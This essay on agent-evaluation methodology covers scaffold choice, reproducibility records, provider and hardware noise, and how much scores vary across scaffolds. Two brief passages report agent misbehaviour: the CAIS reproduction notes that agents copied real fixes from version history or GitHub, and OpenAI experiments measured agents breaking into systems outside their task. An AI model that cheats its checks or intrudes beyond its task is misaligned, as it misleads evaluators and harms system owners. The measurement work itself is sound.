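*Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding agents, offers the untested intuition that success rises with scaffold complexity at first and then flattens or falls. It also reports an experiment in which an automated system started with a shell-only scaffold and added parts to it. Long-term memory raised the score by 5.6 points, tools by 3.3, and middleware (code that runs between the model and its tools) by 2.2, while the new system prompt lowered it by 2.3. The finished scaffold also helped models from four families. If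 that pattern holds elsewhere, an evaluator who wants a richer scaffold for several developers' models should add tools or memory before adding long instructions to the prompt, because the instructions are more likely to suit only the model they were written for.

A minimal scaffold is the better default for comparing models, unless the tasks need tools that a shell lacks, such as a browser. A richer scaffold may also be fairer to older or smaller models if the goal is to measure how useful they are to people who would give them proper tools.

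### General or task-specific

A task-specific scaffold includes knowledge of one kind of task. CORE-Agent, for instance, has prompts written for CORE-Bench Hard, a benchmark in which the agent reproduces the results of published papers from their code. A general scaffold uses the same prompts and tools for every task. This saves work and makes benchmarks easier to compare, but it may lower scores.

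The main test of this trade-off is the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), led by researchers at Princeton. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2026) reports 21,730 runs with 9 models on 9 benchmarks, at a cost of about $40,000. Before HAL, only two of the nine benchmarks had results for four or more of these models under the same scaffold.

HAL's evaluation harness accepts any scaffold that provides a Python function that takes a task and returns a response. It keeps the scaffold's software separate from the benchmark's because the two often need conflicting versions of the same library. It records every model call and its cost, and it can spread tasks over hundreds of virtual machines. Kapoor and colleagues estimate that adding a benchmark used to take one person up to a week and now takes hours.

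Most of the nine benchmarks were run with a specialist scaffold, one that earlier researchers had written for that benchmark. Three were also run with a new general scaffold built on smolagents. Two of those three allow a comparison between the general scaffold and a specialist, which was CORE-Agent on CORE-Bench Hard and SWE-agent on SWE-bench Verified Mini. Each comparison covers 12 model settings, because some of the nine models ran at two levels of reasoning effort. The third benchmark, TAU-bench's airline tasks, does not allow a comparison because leaked examples disqualified the specialist. A grading error also affects the general scaffold's scores there.

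The task-specific scaffold won 9 of the 12 comparisons on CORE-Bench Hard and 11 of 12 on SWE-bench Verified Mini. If both kinds of scaffold were equally likely to win and the comparisons were independent, nine or more wins would happen about 7% of the time and eleven or more about 0.3%. The comparisons are not independent, because they share tasks and closely related models, but luck is still a poor explanation for the SWE-bench result. The general scaffold was cheaper in 20 of the 24 comparisons. However, an agent can also be cheap because it gives up early, so cost per solved task is a more useful measure for buyers.

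The result is only a limited guide to choosing a scaffold in late 2026. HAL tested one general scaffold, so it can't separate the effect of generality from the quality of that scaffold's design. The strongest models it tested were GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1. If newer models need less help from a scaffold, as the mini-SWE-agent results suggest, the advantage of specialist scaffolds may have shrunk. Part of that advantage may also come from being tailored to the benchmark, which would not help a customer whose tasks are different.

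HAL also shows that two task-specific scaffolds for the same kind of task can favour different models. Kapoor and colleagues ran two web-browsing scaffolds on Online Mind2Web, a set of tasks on real websites. Claude models did better with Browser-Use, which automates a browser, and OpenAI's models did better with SeeAct, which works from screenshots. An evaluator who used only one of these scaffolds would have unintentionally favoured one developer.

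Moving a benchmark to a general scaffold can raise or lower scores. *UniACE* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2026) moved seven benchmarks from their original scaffolds to a shared one. DeepSeek-V3.2 fell from 81.1% to 45.6% on the retail tasks of τ²-bench, while GPT-3.5-Turbo rose from 36.7% to 63.3% on a set of database tasks. Given a drop as large as DeepSeek's, evaluators should check the trajectories before attributing a low score under a new general scaffold to a weakness of the model.

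For a comparison on one benchmark, a specialist scaffold that works with every model is a reasonable choice, since all the models get the same help. A general scaffold is better for comparing a model's results across several kinds of task. Bandel and colleagues did this with five agent architectures, five models and six benchmarks, without customising anything for a particular environment. *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026) reports that, in their comparison of closed models, the choice of model explained more of the variation than the choice of architecture, although architecture still mattered for any given model.

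### Maintained or frozen

A scaffold needs maintenance because the model services it depends on keep changing, even though freezing it would let next year's run use exactly the same code. When OpenAI removed the "stop" option from the interface for o3 and o4-mini, several of HAL's scaffolds broke, and Kapoor and colleagues had to repair them. LiteLLM, a library that many scaffolds use to reach different providers, at first lacked support for GPT-5's reasoning. A scaffold that nobody maintains will eventually fail to run a new model or, worse, run it badly without reporting an error.

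Maintaining a scaffold can make its old and new results harder to compare. Version 1 of mini-SWE-agent read commands from the model's ordinary text and set the temperature (how much randomness goes into the model's choice of words) to zero where it could. Version 2 uses the structured tool requests that providers offer and leaves the temperature at the provider's default. The SWE-bench team warns that results from the two versions are not necessarily comparable, so a table that lists only "mini-SWE-agent" could contain results from two different setups.

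Evaluators should choose a maintained scaffold and use one release of it for the whole comparison. If a later model needs a newer release, they should rerun at least one older model under it. A change in the older model's score would warn that results from the two releases may not be comparable, but a stable score for one model wouldn't prove that the new release affects all models equally.

Kapoor and colleagues planned to maintain HAL for two years, adding new benchmarks, new models and stronger scaffolds. The project nevertheless appears to have archived its code repository in July 2026. Archiving makes a repository read-only. Anyone can still copy and run the code, and archiving does not affect the conclusions of the published runs. But users can no longer expect the maintainers to fix bugs or update the code when a provider changes its interface.

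A laboratory that still wants to use HAL should make its own copy and set aside time for repairs. It should also reproduce one of HAL's published results before testing anything new, because the repairs might change the scores. Someone starting from scratch would probably do better with Inspect or Harbor. A buyer should treat HAL's leaderboard as a record of the models it covers, since it may never include models now on sale.

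### Working with every provider

A shared scaffold is useful only if every model in the comparison can operate it. The SWE-agent team lists LiteLLM, OpenRouter and Portkey among the ways to connect mini-SWE-agent to different providers. But even a model that connects and answers every call may do badly because the scaffold requires actions in a form that the model handles poorly.

Scaffolds that read actions from ordinary text, as Terminus 2 does, work with any model that produces text, though a malformed reply can waste a step. Structured tool requests largely avoid this problem, but they need a provider that supports them and a model trained to use them. When Zhu, Li and colleagues replaced a text format with structured requests in their scaffold, GPT-3.5-Turbo improved on the database tasks, and they think fewer parsing failures explain most of the gain. They also found that models not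 trained to use structured requests, such as Llama-2-70B, tend to break the required format. Current frontier models have this training, so structured requests are usually safer for them. EvalScope supports both methods and uses structured requests by default.

Even a neutral interface can suit one developer's models better than another's. When CAIS ran OpenAI's models on SWE-bench Pro, GPT-5.4 scored 50.5% under Terminus 2 and 54.7% under Codex, while the smaller GPT-5.4 nano scored 37.4% and 52.1%. Claude models showed no such loss when CAIS compared its Terminus 2 results with Anthropic's published figures. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 51.4% against 51.6%, and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 56.7% against 53.4%. Anthropic's figures come from a different setup, so this is weaker evidence than the direct comparison with Codex. Still, an evaluator who compares the two companies' models only under Terminus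 2 should expect to underestimate OpenAI's models, particularly the small ones.

If a neutral scaffold may be biased against some models, it is better to add a second neutral scaffold that differs in the feature that may cause the bias. Running each company's models in its own agent would again mix the effects of the scaffold and the model. For example, if a bare terminal may hurt OpenAI's models, OpenHands would be a better check than a second terminal-only scaffold because it has a file editor. Another terminal-only scaffold would probably repeat the bias.

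### A worked choice

Suppose a research group wants to know which of five models is best at technical work on a command line. Two come from OpenAI, two from Anthropic and one from Google. The group has chosen Terminal-Bench 2.0 and can afford one full set of runs, possibly two.

1. Rule out scaffolds that favour a competitor. Codex, Claude Code and Google's Gemini CLI drop out, even though Codex is open.

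2. Rule out scaffolds that don't fit the tasks. Agentless can only produce patches, and SWE-agent's special commands are for editing a code repository. mini-SWE-agent could do most of the work but is awkward with programs that wait for input. Terminus 2, OpenHands and Inspect's ReAct agent remain.

3. Prefer a scaffold with published scores on the same tasks, because they let the group check its installation. Terminus 2 has many, including 62.9% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 64.7% for GPT-5.3-Codex. The group fixes one release of Harbor, which includes Terminus 2, and reproduces one of these scores. If the result is ten points off, it finds out why before going further.

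4. Try all five models on a few terminal tasks from outside the benchmark and read the trajectories. Suppose one model wraps its JSON in an extra line of text and the parser rejects it. The group can repair the parser for everyone, and should publish the change. It should not rewrite the prompt to help the model that is doing worst.

5. Work out the size of the job. The benchmark's official leaderboard requires five attempts at each of the 89 tasks, or 445 per model and 2,225 for all five. In the public records that Guo and colleagues analysed, the median attempt under Terminus 2 took 5.3 minutes with Claude Opus 4.6 and 8.9 with GPT-5.3-Codex. At seven minutes each, the runs would take about 260 hours one after another, or a little over five hours with 50 at a time. Roughly a fifth of the attempts in those records ran out of time, so a slow model service could lower a score without the model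 being any less capable.

6. Decide before seeing any scores when to use the second scaffold. The group might commit to running OpenHands on any two models from different developers that finish within ten points of each other. The ten-point margin is a judgement, but CAIS's results for OpenAI's models show that a scaffold can move a score by that much. If the models finish in the same order under both scaffolds, the group can report that order with more confidence. If the order changes, it should publish both sets of scores and leave the two models unranked.

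## Fixing and recording the conditions so that another laboratory can repeat the run

Suppose the group in that example publishes only the name "Terminus 2" and its five scores, and a second laboratory then scores one of the models eight points lower. Neither laboratory can find out why. In *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves*, Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026) describe an afternoon they spent on a real case of this kind. Two reports gave SWE-bench Verified scores about ten points apart for nominally the same model. One report used the official scaffold and the other a custom one. The maintainers of the official scaffold had since moved its version label to different code, so it was hard to tell even which version had produced the score.

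### What public code makes possible

An open scaffold lets another team run the same test. Without one, a score can be hard to reproduce even if the model is public. Anyone can download OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, but OpenAI published the model's scores with tools without disclosing the tools or the scaffold. *In harmony with gpt-oss* (Mavrin, 2026) reports that nobody had independently reproduced those scores by March 2026. The larger gpt-oss-120b has a published score of 62.4% on SWE-bench Verified but scores 26% on the benchmark's own leaderboard.

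Mavrin worked out the missing conditions from the models' behaviour. gpt-oss-120b called a tool named apply_patch 860 times in its logged leaderboard runs, although the scaffold offered no such tool. Mavrin took this for a habit from training and looked for others by giving gpt-oss-20b no tool definitions and recording which tools it tried to call. Mavrin then modified mini-SWE-agent to offer those tools and to exchange messages in the model's own format instead of ChatCompletions. With this scaffold, gpt-oss-20b scored 60.4% at high reasoning effort and 53.3% at medium effort, compared with OpenAI's published scores of 60.7% and 53.2%.

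The close agreement between Mavrin's scores and OpenAI's is good evidence that OpenAI's scores are real, but weaker evidence that the new scaffold resembles OpenAI's, because quite different scaffolds can reach the same score. At high effort, Mavrin restarted any attempt that overflowed the context window, and repeated this until the model gave a final answer. If OpenAI counted such attempts as failures, the two runs followed different rules and their close agreement is partly luck. The method also needs a model that anyone can download, because outsiders can use a closed model only through the interface that the developer provides.

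Public code also lets a team test a competitor's model under the same conditions, which supplies the run B(M₂, H₁) missing from a table with a different scaffold in each row. The code doesn't have to be public for this, as long as the scaffold accepts other companies' models. For example, the Terminal-Bench team ran Z.ai's GLM 5.2 under Claude Code on version 3.0 of the benchmark and got 5.1%. But someone has to read the prompts and the parser to find out whether such a low score comes from the model or from a bad fit with the scaffold.

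When a scaffold's code is published, other teams can change one part at a time. Mavrin changed the tools and the message format together, so the final scores don't show how much each contributed, but anyone can now undo one of the two changes in the published scaffold. Mavrin tested one smaller change separately. OpenAI's documentation puts tool definitions in the "developer" message, but the model did not call the tools reliably until the definitions were moved to the "system" message. Few papers would mention this detail when describing a scaffold.

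Finally, because Harbor and the task containers are public, outsiders can find and fix faults in the tests. CAIS noticed that agents with a command shell could solve SWE-bench Pro tasks by looking up the real fix, either in the version history stored with the code or on GitHub. It hid the history, blocked GitHub's addresses, and published both changes. CAIS warns that Harbor's official copies of the tasks may still lack these changes, so two laboratories that both report "SWE-bench Pro, run in Harbor" may have run different tests.

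### Repeating, reproducing and comparing

A team repeats a run by running the same setup again and checking that the score is the same. It needs the code, the exact settings, the same model, and some idea of how much the score varies by chance.

Chance affects scores more than most results tables show. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) analyzes 60,000 trajectories from three models and two scaffolds on SWE-bench Verified, and finds that the pass rate from a single run varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on which run was picked. The standard deviation between runs was more than 1.5 points even at temperature zero, which should in principle make a model choose the same words every time. *WatchPoint* (2026), which tests web development, compares two runs at temperature zero that should have been identical. Of 980 tasks, 113 (11.5%) passed in one run and failed in the other.

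A repeat therefore succeeds if the score falls within the expected range, which is wide when each laboratory has only one run. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) cites an estimate that detecting a two-point difference on SWE-bench Verified takes about nine runs, and detecting a one-point difference takes about 36. If one laboratory publishes 63% from a single run and another gets 61% from a single run, the second has no reason to say that it failed to repeat the result.

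Reproducing a result elsewhere is harder, because the second laboratory has its own machines and its own account with a model provider. It needs the first laboratory's container image, memory and time limits, network rules and details of model access. It also needs the first laboratory's trajectories, since the most direct way to explain a gap in results is to find tasks where the two runs had different outcomes and see where the trajectories diverge.

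Comparing models across laboratories requires matching the conditions as well as disclosing them. Suppose laboratory A reports 60% for one model and laboratory B reports 55% for another. Both have also run a third model, which scored 52% at A and 48% at B. Four of the five points between the first two models may then come from differences in the laboratories' conditions. Subtracting those four points is only a rough correction, because a condition such as a short time limit at B would hurt a slow model more than a fast one. If the difference matters, one laboratory should run both models.

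### What to pin and publish

NIST says consistent practices for reproducible evaluation are "only beginning to emerge", so laboratories mostly decide for themselves what to record. Pinning a setting means fixing it at one exact version or value. The table lists what a second laboratory would need to repeat the run.

| What to pin | What to record |
|---|---|
| Scaffold | The commit (an identifier for one exact state of the code) and any local changes |
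| Prompts | The full text, including instructions that the scaffold adds for particular models |
| Tools | Names, descriptions, argument formats, error messages, and their place in the prompt |
| Budgets | Maximum steps, tokens (the word fragments in which services count text), time per command and per task, and cost |
| Reasoning effort | The value requested, and a check that the service applied it |
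| Attempts | The number per task, the rule for combining them, and the errors that trigger a restart |
| Model access | The dated snapshot of the model, the provider, the interface, and the dates of the run |
| Container image | The digest |
| Machine limits | Guaranteed and maximum memory and processors per task, and the number of tasks running at once |
| Network | The addresses that the agent can and cannot reach |
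| Tasks and grader | The list of tasks and the grader's commit, since a corrected grader can reorder a leaderboard |
| Trajectories | The full record of every attempt, including those that crashed |

A digest is a long number computed from the contents of a container image. If anything in the image changes, so does the digest. Most people instead refer to an image by a tag, such as "latest", which the image's owner can later attach to a new image. A laboratory that downloads the tagged image next year may therefore get different software without warning. Hugging Face's harbor-hf will not start a run without exact commits for the code, the model and the benchmark, and digests for the image and every task.

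Trajectories are the most useful item on the list because they record what happened during the run, while the other items describe what the laboratory intended. If a configuration file sets reasoning effort to high but the service does not apply the setting, the trajectories may contain unusually short reasoning. Trajectories also contain the tasks and often working solutions, which could end up in a later model's training data if published. A laboratory with private tasks might show its trajectories only to reviewers.

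Laboratories should also keep the files the agent produced. Terminal-Bench 3.0 saves these files at the end of each attempt and grades them in a separate container. When someone corrects a grader, the team can regrade the saved files without paying for new runs.

Some agents alter their own setup as they work, for example by saving notes that later prompts include. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026) therefore proposes a format that also covers changes made during a run. It gives an example of why safety tests need the same records as capability tests. In preliminary OpenAI experiments, replacing the research setup with a production scaffold and system prompt could reduce agents' measured tendency to break into systems outside their task by more than 100-fold. A safety result reported without its scaffold could be wrong by far more than the few points by which a coding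 benchmark score might be off.

### The Harness Card

Zhang and colleagues want every benchmark submission to include a "Harness Card", a one-page description of the scaffold and the conditions around it. The card has seven headings: execution, tools, context, scheduling, observability, verification and governance. Under scheduling, for example, the evaluator describes the agent loop and the rules for stopping, retrying and delegating. Observability covers the logs and whether someone can audit failures. Governance covers permissions, the handling of passwords and other secrets, and the points where a human must approve an action.

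They fill in a card for the most elaborate of the three scaffolds in their own experiment, which allows 50 steps of up to 120 seconds each. The context holds at most 32,000 tokens, the scaffold summarises old steps, and a keyword search retrieves the five most relevant ones. A failed tool call gets three attempts with increasingly long pauses between them, and the agent can go back up to three checkpoints. From the card, a reader can see that this agent works under very different conditions from one that keeps its whole record and never retries.

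A vendor can also fill in the card for an agent whose code is secret, because it can state a step limit without publishing the program. But the card has too little detail for anyone to rebuild the scaffold from it, so it is best used as an index to the code. Its entry for tools, for example, reads "Task-relevant tools; minimal schema; structured errors", which fits many different sets of tools. Zhang and colleagues add a much longer specification in an appendix and say that a reader needs this level of detail to repeat the experiment.

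They also overstate what the card can do when they claim that comparing two cards tells a reader whether a difference in score comes from the model, the scaffold or the interaction between them. The cards show only which settings differ, not how much each difference affects the score.

The minimum fields include little about the model, omitting its snapshot, provider and reasoning effort. They also omit the memory limit. Zhang and colleagues give their model settings in a separate table, which lists the providers and a limit of 4,096 tokens per reply. For everything else they used each provider's defaults. This treated the three models fairly at the time, but a provider can change its defaults, so a later team that follows the same description may run the models with different settings.

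### What benchmark papers disclose

Moghadasi and Ghaderi read twelve well-known benchmark papers and their public code repositories to see how much a reader could learn about the runs. Eight of the papers introduce agent benchmarks, including SWE-bench and WebArena (a set of tasks on websites). The other four introduce older benchmarks of single questions or short programs. Moghadasi and Ghaderi gave a separate score of 0, 0.5 or 1 to each paper's description of the benchmark, the scaffold and environment, the model settings, the cost, and the reasons for failures. They did not score the older benchmarks on the scaffold and environment.

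The agent papers averaged 0.38 and the older ones 0.66. None of the eight agent papers reported the money, tokens or time used to run the models. None pinned its container image with a digest, so none got full marks for the scaffold and environment. AgentBench scored highest at 0.70, partly because it includes a table that counts failures by type in each environment. SWE-bench and GAIA, a test of general assistants, both scored lowest at 0.20.

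In Moghadasi and Ghaderi's own figures, the scaffold field raises the agent papers' average, although they say it lowers it. The field averaged 0.44, and without it the agent papers would score about 0.36. Most of the gap between the agent papers and the older papers comes from cost, where the older papers averaged 0.50, and from imprecise descriptions of the benchmark version and task subset.

One person scored each paper in a single pass, and some of the scores look inconsistent. SWE-bench got half marks for its model settings because it doesn't name the software that ran its open model, but AgentBench left out the same detail and got full marks. Scoring both the same way would either raise SWE-bench from 0.20 to 0.30 or lower AgentBench from 0.70 to 0.60, and neither change would alter the overall findings. A bigger limitation is that these papers introduce benchmarks and most date from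 before today's scaffolds, so they provide little evidence of how well developers document the scores they publish in 2026.

Moghadasi and Ghaderi found omissions but no false statements, and concluded that the evaluation software should write the record itself. Their two sample patches, for SWE-agent and a web-browsing framework, take about 30 lines each and save a small file after every run. The file includes details that the Harness Card lacks, including the model's name, the provider, the date, the grader's version and the cost. Neither format has a field for reasoning effort or memory limits, so a laboratory that adopts both should still add those two.

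### What still varies under an identical open scaffold

Two laboratories can run the same scaffold commit and still get different scores if they reach the model through different providers. Epoch AI tested this with several open models on GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 multiple-choice science questions, answered without tools. It changed only the provider and averaged four runs for each pairing of model and provider. The scores differed between providers for every model.

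Some providers rejected requests because of rate limits, and others returned empty or unfinished answers. Several capped replies at a shorter length than they advertised. Amazon Bedrock did not receive the reasoning-effort setting for gpt-oss-120b when the request came through the intermediary OpenRouter, so the model performed the same at low, medium and high effort. Providers also handled the recently released GLM-4.6 noticeably worse than an established model, which is a problem for evaluators because they usually want to test a model in its first days.

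Epoch AI retried failed requests up to three times and counted those that still failed as wrong answers. It normally clears errors before reporting a score, so the differences look larger here than they otherwise would. But an agent is more exposed to a faulty service because it makes many calls. If one reply in a hundred is cut off, about 40% of attempts with 50 calls will include at least one cut-off reply. Whether such an attempt can still succeed depends on the scaffold's retry rule.

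The choice of interface also matters with a single provider. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI reports gains of up to 3% on SWE-bench Verified from using its newer Responses interface instead of ChatCompletions. If an evaluator names only the scaffold and the model, readers have to guess which interface the scaffold used.

Memory and processing limits can matter just as much. Anthropic noticed that its Terminal-Bench 2.0 scores didn't match the official leaderboard, and that up to 6% of its tasks were failing because containers crashed. The benchmark recommends an amount of memory and processing power for each task. Anthropic's system guaranteed that amount but also treated it as a maximum, and shut down any container that exceeded it even briefly. The service behind the official leaderboard lets containers exceed the limit briefly.

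Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) tests six resource configurations, from strict limits (1x) to no limits, with the same Claude model, scaffold and tasks. The score rose by 6 points from strict limits to none (p < 0.01). Infrastructure errors fell from 5.8% of tasks at 1x to 2.1% at three times the recommended resources (3x), and to 0.5% without limits. Up to 3x, the score did not change significantly (p = 0.40), because most of the attempts that crashed would have failed anyway. From 3x to no limits, the score rose by almost 4 points while errors fell by only 1.6, so fewer crashes can explain less than half of that rise. With more memory, the model could also install large libraries or run heavy test suites that tighter limits had ruled out.

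Tight limits can also favour one model over another. In a task about fitting a statistical network, some models start by installing the usual Python data-science libraries and run out of memory before they write any code. Others write the mathematics using only the standard library and succeed. Both approaches are reasonable, but which model passes depends on the memory limit. Anthropic found the same trend in several of its own models, and thinks it holds for other companies' models but has not tested them rigorously.

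Epoch AI thinks the environment usually has little effect unless something in it is broken or lets agents cheat. Anthropic's results on SWE-bench fit this view. Giving 227 problems up to five times the memory, with ten attempts at each problem, raised the score by only 1.54 points. Hardware should not be ignored on Terminal-Bench, however, because it has tasks such as compiling large programs.

Anthropic advises benchmark developers to specify a guaranteed amount of computing resources and a higher maximum for each task, chosen so that scores at the two levels differ by no more than chance would explain. For Terminal-Bench 2.0, a maximum of three times the guaranteed amount meets this condition. Anthropic also advises readers to be sceptical of leads below three percentage points until they know that the configurations match. Time of day may add to the noise. Anthropic has seen pass rates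 vary with it, probably because the model service slows down when it is busy, but hasn't measured the effect. Spreading runs over several days is an easy precaution.

Problems with the environment can affect which tasks are run as well as the score. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI ran only 477 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified when it tested o3 and o4-mini, because the rest caused infrastructure problems. The 23 missing tasks make up 4.6% of the benchmark, so a percentage reported without the number of tasks could hide a difference of several points.

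No record can fully specify a closed model. A provider can point a name such as "gpt-4o" at a new version without telling anyone, so two papers that use the name months apart may describe different models. Moghadasi and Ghaderi ask for the date of the run so that readers can check it against the provider's list of changes, but not every provider has to keep one. A dated snapshot is better where the developer offers one. Once the developer withdraws the model, nobody outside the company can repeat the run, and the saved trajectories and files are the only evidence left.

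An evaluator can protect against some of this by including one open model in every comparison and running it on the evaluator's own machines. That model's weights never change, so if its score moves between two rounds of testing by more than chance would explain, something else in the setup has changed. This doesn't help with benchmarks that depend on the live web. Terminal-Bench 3.0 gives agents internet access, though its instructions forbid looking for solutions, and the pages they read will be different next year.

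### The SWE-bench Pro reproduction

The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) tested its own setup, which helps interpret the gaps that remain. It ran every task with 8 processors, 16 GB of memory and a 100-minute time limit, and set OpenAI's models to their highest reasoning effort. The table compares its results under Terminus 2 and Codex, some of which appeared in the discussion of scaffold choice, with the developers' published scores.

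| Model | Terminus 2, run by CAIS | Codex, run by CAIS | Developer's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 50.5% | 54.7% | 57.7% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 38.3% | 50.7% | 54.4% |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 37.4% | 52.1% | 52.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 51.4% | not run | 51.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 56.7% | not run | 53.4% |

The gap between the first two columns is the easiest to interpret, because one team ran the same models on the same benchmark in the same evaluation harness. Codex added 4.2 points for GPT-5.4, 12.4 for mini and 14.7 for nano. The gaps for mini and nano are far larger than chance would explain, so the scaffold almost certainly matters for the small models, but the results don't show which part of Codex helps. One candidate is the apply_patch tool, which Mavrin copied from Codex and which Terminus 2 lacks. Adding the tool to Terminus 2 and running nano again would test this.

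CAIS's Codex runs differ from OpenAI's scores by 0.3 points for nano, 3.0 for GPT-5.4 and 3.7 for mini. The close match for nano makes a serious fault in the installation unlikely. For the other two, chance may explain part of the gap. If single runs vary as much as on SWE-bench Verified, where the standard deviation is about 1.5 points, the difference between two runs has a standard deviation of about 2.1. A gap of 3.0 would then be unremarkable, and one of 3.7 would be unusual but possible.

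Both gaps go in the same direction, though, so the setups may really differ, for example in the Codex release or the time limits. The fixes that CAIS made could also explain the gaps. If OpenAI's agents could still see the version history or reach GitHub, they may have copied the real fix in some of their successes, and a larger model may be better at finding it. The scores alone are no evidence that this happened. For GPT-5.4, the gap is about 22 of the 731 tasks, and OpenAI's trajectories for the tasks on which the two runs disagree would probably show which explanation is right.

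Claude Opus 4.6 scored 3.3 points higher in CAIS's run than in Anthropic's. Outsiders can therefore sometimes exceed a developer's own score, even with a scaffold that offers only a terminal. But CAIS did not run Anthropic's scaffold, so the gap doesn't show that Terminus 2 is the better scaffold. Hardware, budgets, reasoning effort or chance could also explain the gap. So could an undiscovered leak, since CAIS says that its fixes may not be complete.

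These gaps are large enough to change which company appears ahead. In the developers' own figures, GPT-5.4 leads Claude Opus 4.6 by 4.3 points. Under Terminus 2, Claude Opus 4.6 leads by 6.2 points. On each model's better score from CAIS, Claude leads by 2.0 points, which is within the range of chance for single runs. Determining which model is ahead would take several runs of both under a second neutral scaffold.

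## Measuring how much the score depends on the scaffold

CAIS's runs did not settle whether GPT-5.4 or Claude Opus 4.6 is better on SWE-bench Pro, because which model scored higher depended on the scaffold. An evaluator can investigate such a case by running each of several models under each of several scaffolds on the same tasks. The results show how much scores differ between models, how much they differ between scaffolds, and whether the effect of the scaffold depends on the model.

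### The grid and its formulas

Zhang and colleagues ran three models under three scaffolds on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, twice each. H₁, their minimal scaffold, keeps the whole record and never retries a failed tool call. H₂ summarises old steps, offers fewer tools with shorter descriptions, and retries. H₃ adds a check after every step and can return to a checkpoint. The table gives the average pass rate over the two runs, in per cent.

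| Model | H₁ | H₂ | H₃ | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 52.5 | 56.5 | 65.5 | 58.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.0 | 58.5 | 63.5 | 59.0 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 52.0 | 59.0 | 60.5 | 57.2 |
| Mean | 53.2 | 58.0 | 63.2 | 58.1 |

A model's scaffold variance is the variance of the scores in its row. A scaffold's model variance is the variance of the scores in its column. With k scaffolds and n models,

scaffold variance of M = (1/k) Σ over H of [B(M, H) − row mean]²

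model variance of H = (1/n) Σ over M of [B(M, H) − column mean]²

GPT-5.4's scores are 4.0 below, 0.5 below and 4.5 above its row mean, so its scaffold variance is (16 + 0.25 + 20.25)/3 = 12.17. Scaffold variance averages 18.48 over the three rows, and model variance averages 2.37 over the three columns. The ratio of scaffold to model variance is therefore 7.8, which is Zhang and colleagues' main result. The corresponding standard deviations are about 4.3 percentage points for scaffolds and 1.5 for models.

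The interaction is the part of a score that neither the model's average nor the scaffold's average explains:

I(M, H) = B(M, H) − row mean − column mean + overall mean

For Kimi K2.6 under H₂ this is 59.0 − 57.2 − 58.0 + 58.1 = 1.9, so the pair does 1.9 points better than the two averages predict. The variance of all nine scores then splits exactly into three parts:

total variance = variance of row means + variance of column means + variance of I

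19.04 = 0.56 + 16.67 + 1.81

Zhang and colleagues do not publish these three numbers, but all three can be calculated from the table. The 18.48 and the 2.37 each include the interaction (16.67 + 1.81 and 0.56 + 1.81). Leaving it out would raise the ratio to about 30. Zhang and colleagues use the same two names for the variances with and without the interaction, so ratios from two studies are comparable only if both use the same version.

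A ranking reversal occurs when two models change places between two scaffolds. Three pairs of models and three pairs of scaffolds give nine comparisons, and six of them are reversals. Three of the six depend on a half-point gap, which comes from one task in the second run, since those models tied in the first.

The number of reversals is related to the size of the interaction but can't be inferred from it. A tiny interaction can reverse the order of two nearly equal models, and a large one may only widen the lead of a model that is already ahead. Zhang and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the number of reversals alongside the variances.

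### What the ratio of 7.8 rests on

Zhang and colleagues chose three models with similar scores on a public coding leaderboard (45.4, 45.3 and 44.6), which made a small model variance almost certain. The choice fits their thesis, which covers only long tasks and comparable frontier models, but they concede that they have no firm test of "comparable". Scaffolds also affect the leaderboard they used to select the models.

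They also built the scaffolds to differ. H₁ lacks most of what H₂ and H₃ have, and leaving H₁ out lowers the ratio from 7.8 to 3.3. All nine scores are also low. Claude Opus 4.5, which came out before GPT-5.4, solves 76.8% of the full benchmark under mini-SWE-agent, whereas none of these pairs solves more than 65.5% of a subset with about the same mix of difficulty. The setup probably held the models back, perhaps through its limit of 50 steps or of 4,096 tokens per reply. Improving a poor scaffold is likely to gain more points than improving a good one, so the effect may be smaller among the scaffolds people use.

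Chance is harder to assess. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* found a standard deviation of more than 1.5 points between runs of the full 500 tasks, which corresponds to about 3.4 points on 100 tasks. Noise of that size would by itself produce an average model variance of about 3.75 in this grid, more than the 2.37 that Zhang and colleagues measured. Allowing for this noise, the scaffold variance would still be around 15, but the model variance, which is the denominator of the ratio, might be entirely noise.

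The two runs differ by at most one task in each of the nine cells, which suggests much less noise than the other study does. Zhang and colleagues do not explain this close agreement. A third run of a few cells would help show which estimate of the noise is right.

All three models improved by at least 8.5 points from H₁ to H₃, so the grid is good evidence that a scaffold can move a score by about ten points, though it is poor evidence for any particular ratio.

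### Five newer models under four scaffolds

Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Right Fit*, tested newer models on a larger grid. They ran Claude Opus 5, GPT-6 Astra, GLM-5.3, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro under four scaffolds that accept any model: OpenHands, DeepSeek Harness (DSH, with 26 tools), PI (a small scaffold with four tools) and openJiuwen (a framework from which the team assembled a coding agent). They also ran Claude under Claude Code and GPT under Codex. The three benchmarks were TUA-Bench, with 120 general terminal tasks; ALE-CLI, with 99 tasks from professional work; and 63 tasks from version 4 of Terminal-Bench. This makes 66 combinations of model, scaffold and benchmark. Each task counts once in each combination, with no repeat runs.

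The pass rates on Terminal-Bench 4, in per cent, were:

| Model | OpenHands | DSH | PI | openJiuwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 57.1 | 34.9 | 30.2 | 41.3 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 49.2 | 52.4 | 60.3 | 54.0 |
| GLM-5.3 | 41.3 | 42.9 | 31.7 | 41.3 |
| Kimi K3 | 11.1 | 17.5 | 11.1 | 28.6 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 3.2 | 9.5 | 6.3 | 7.9 |

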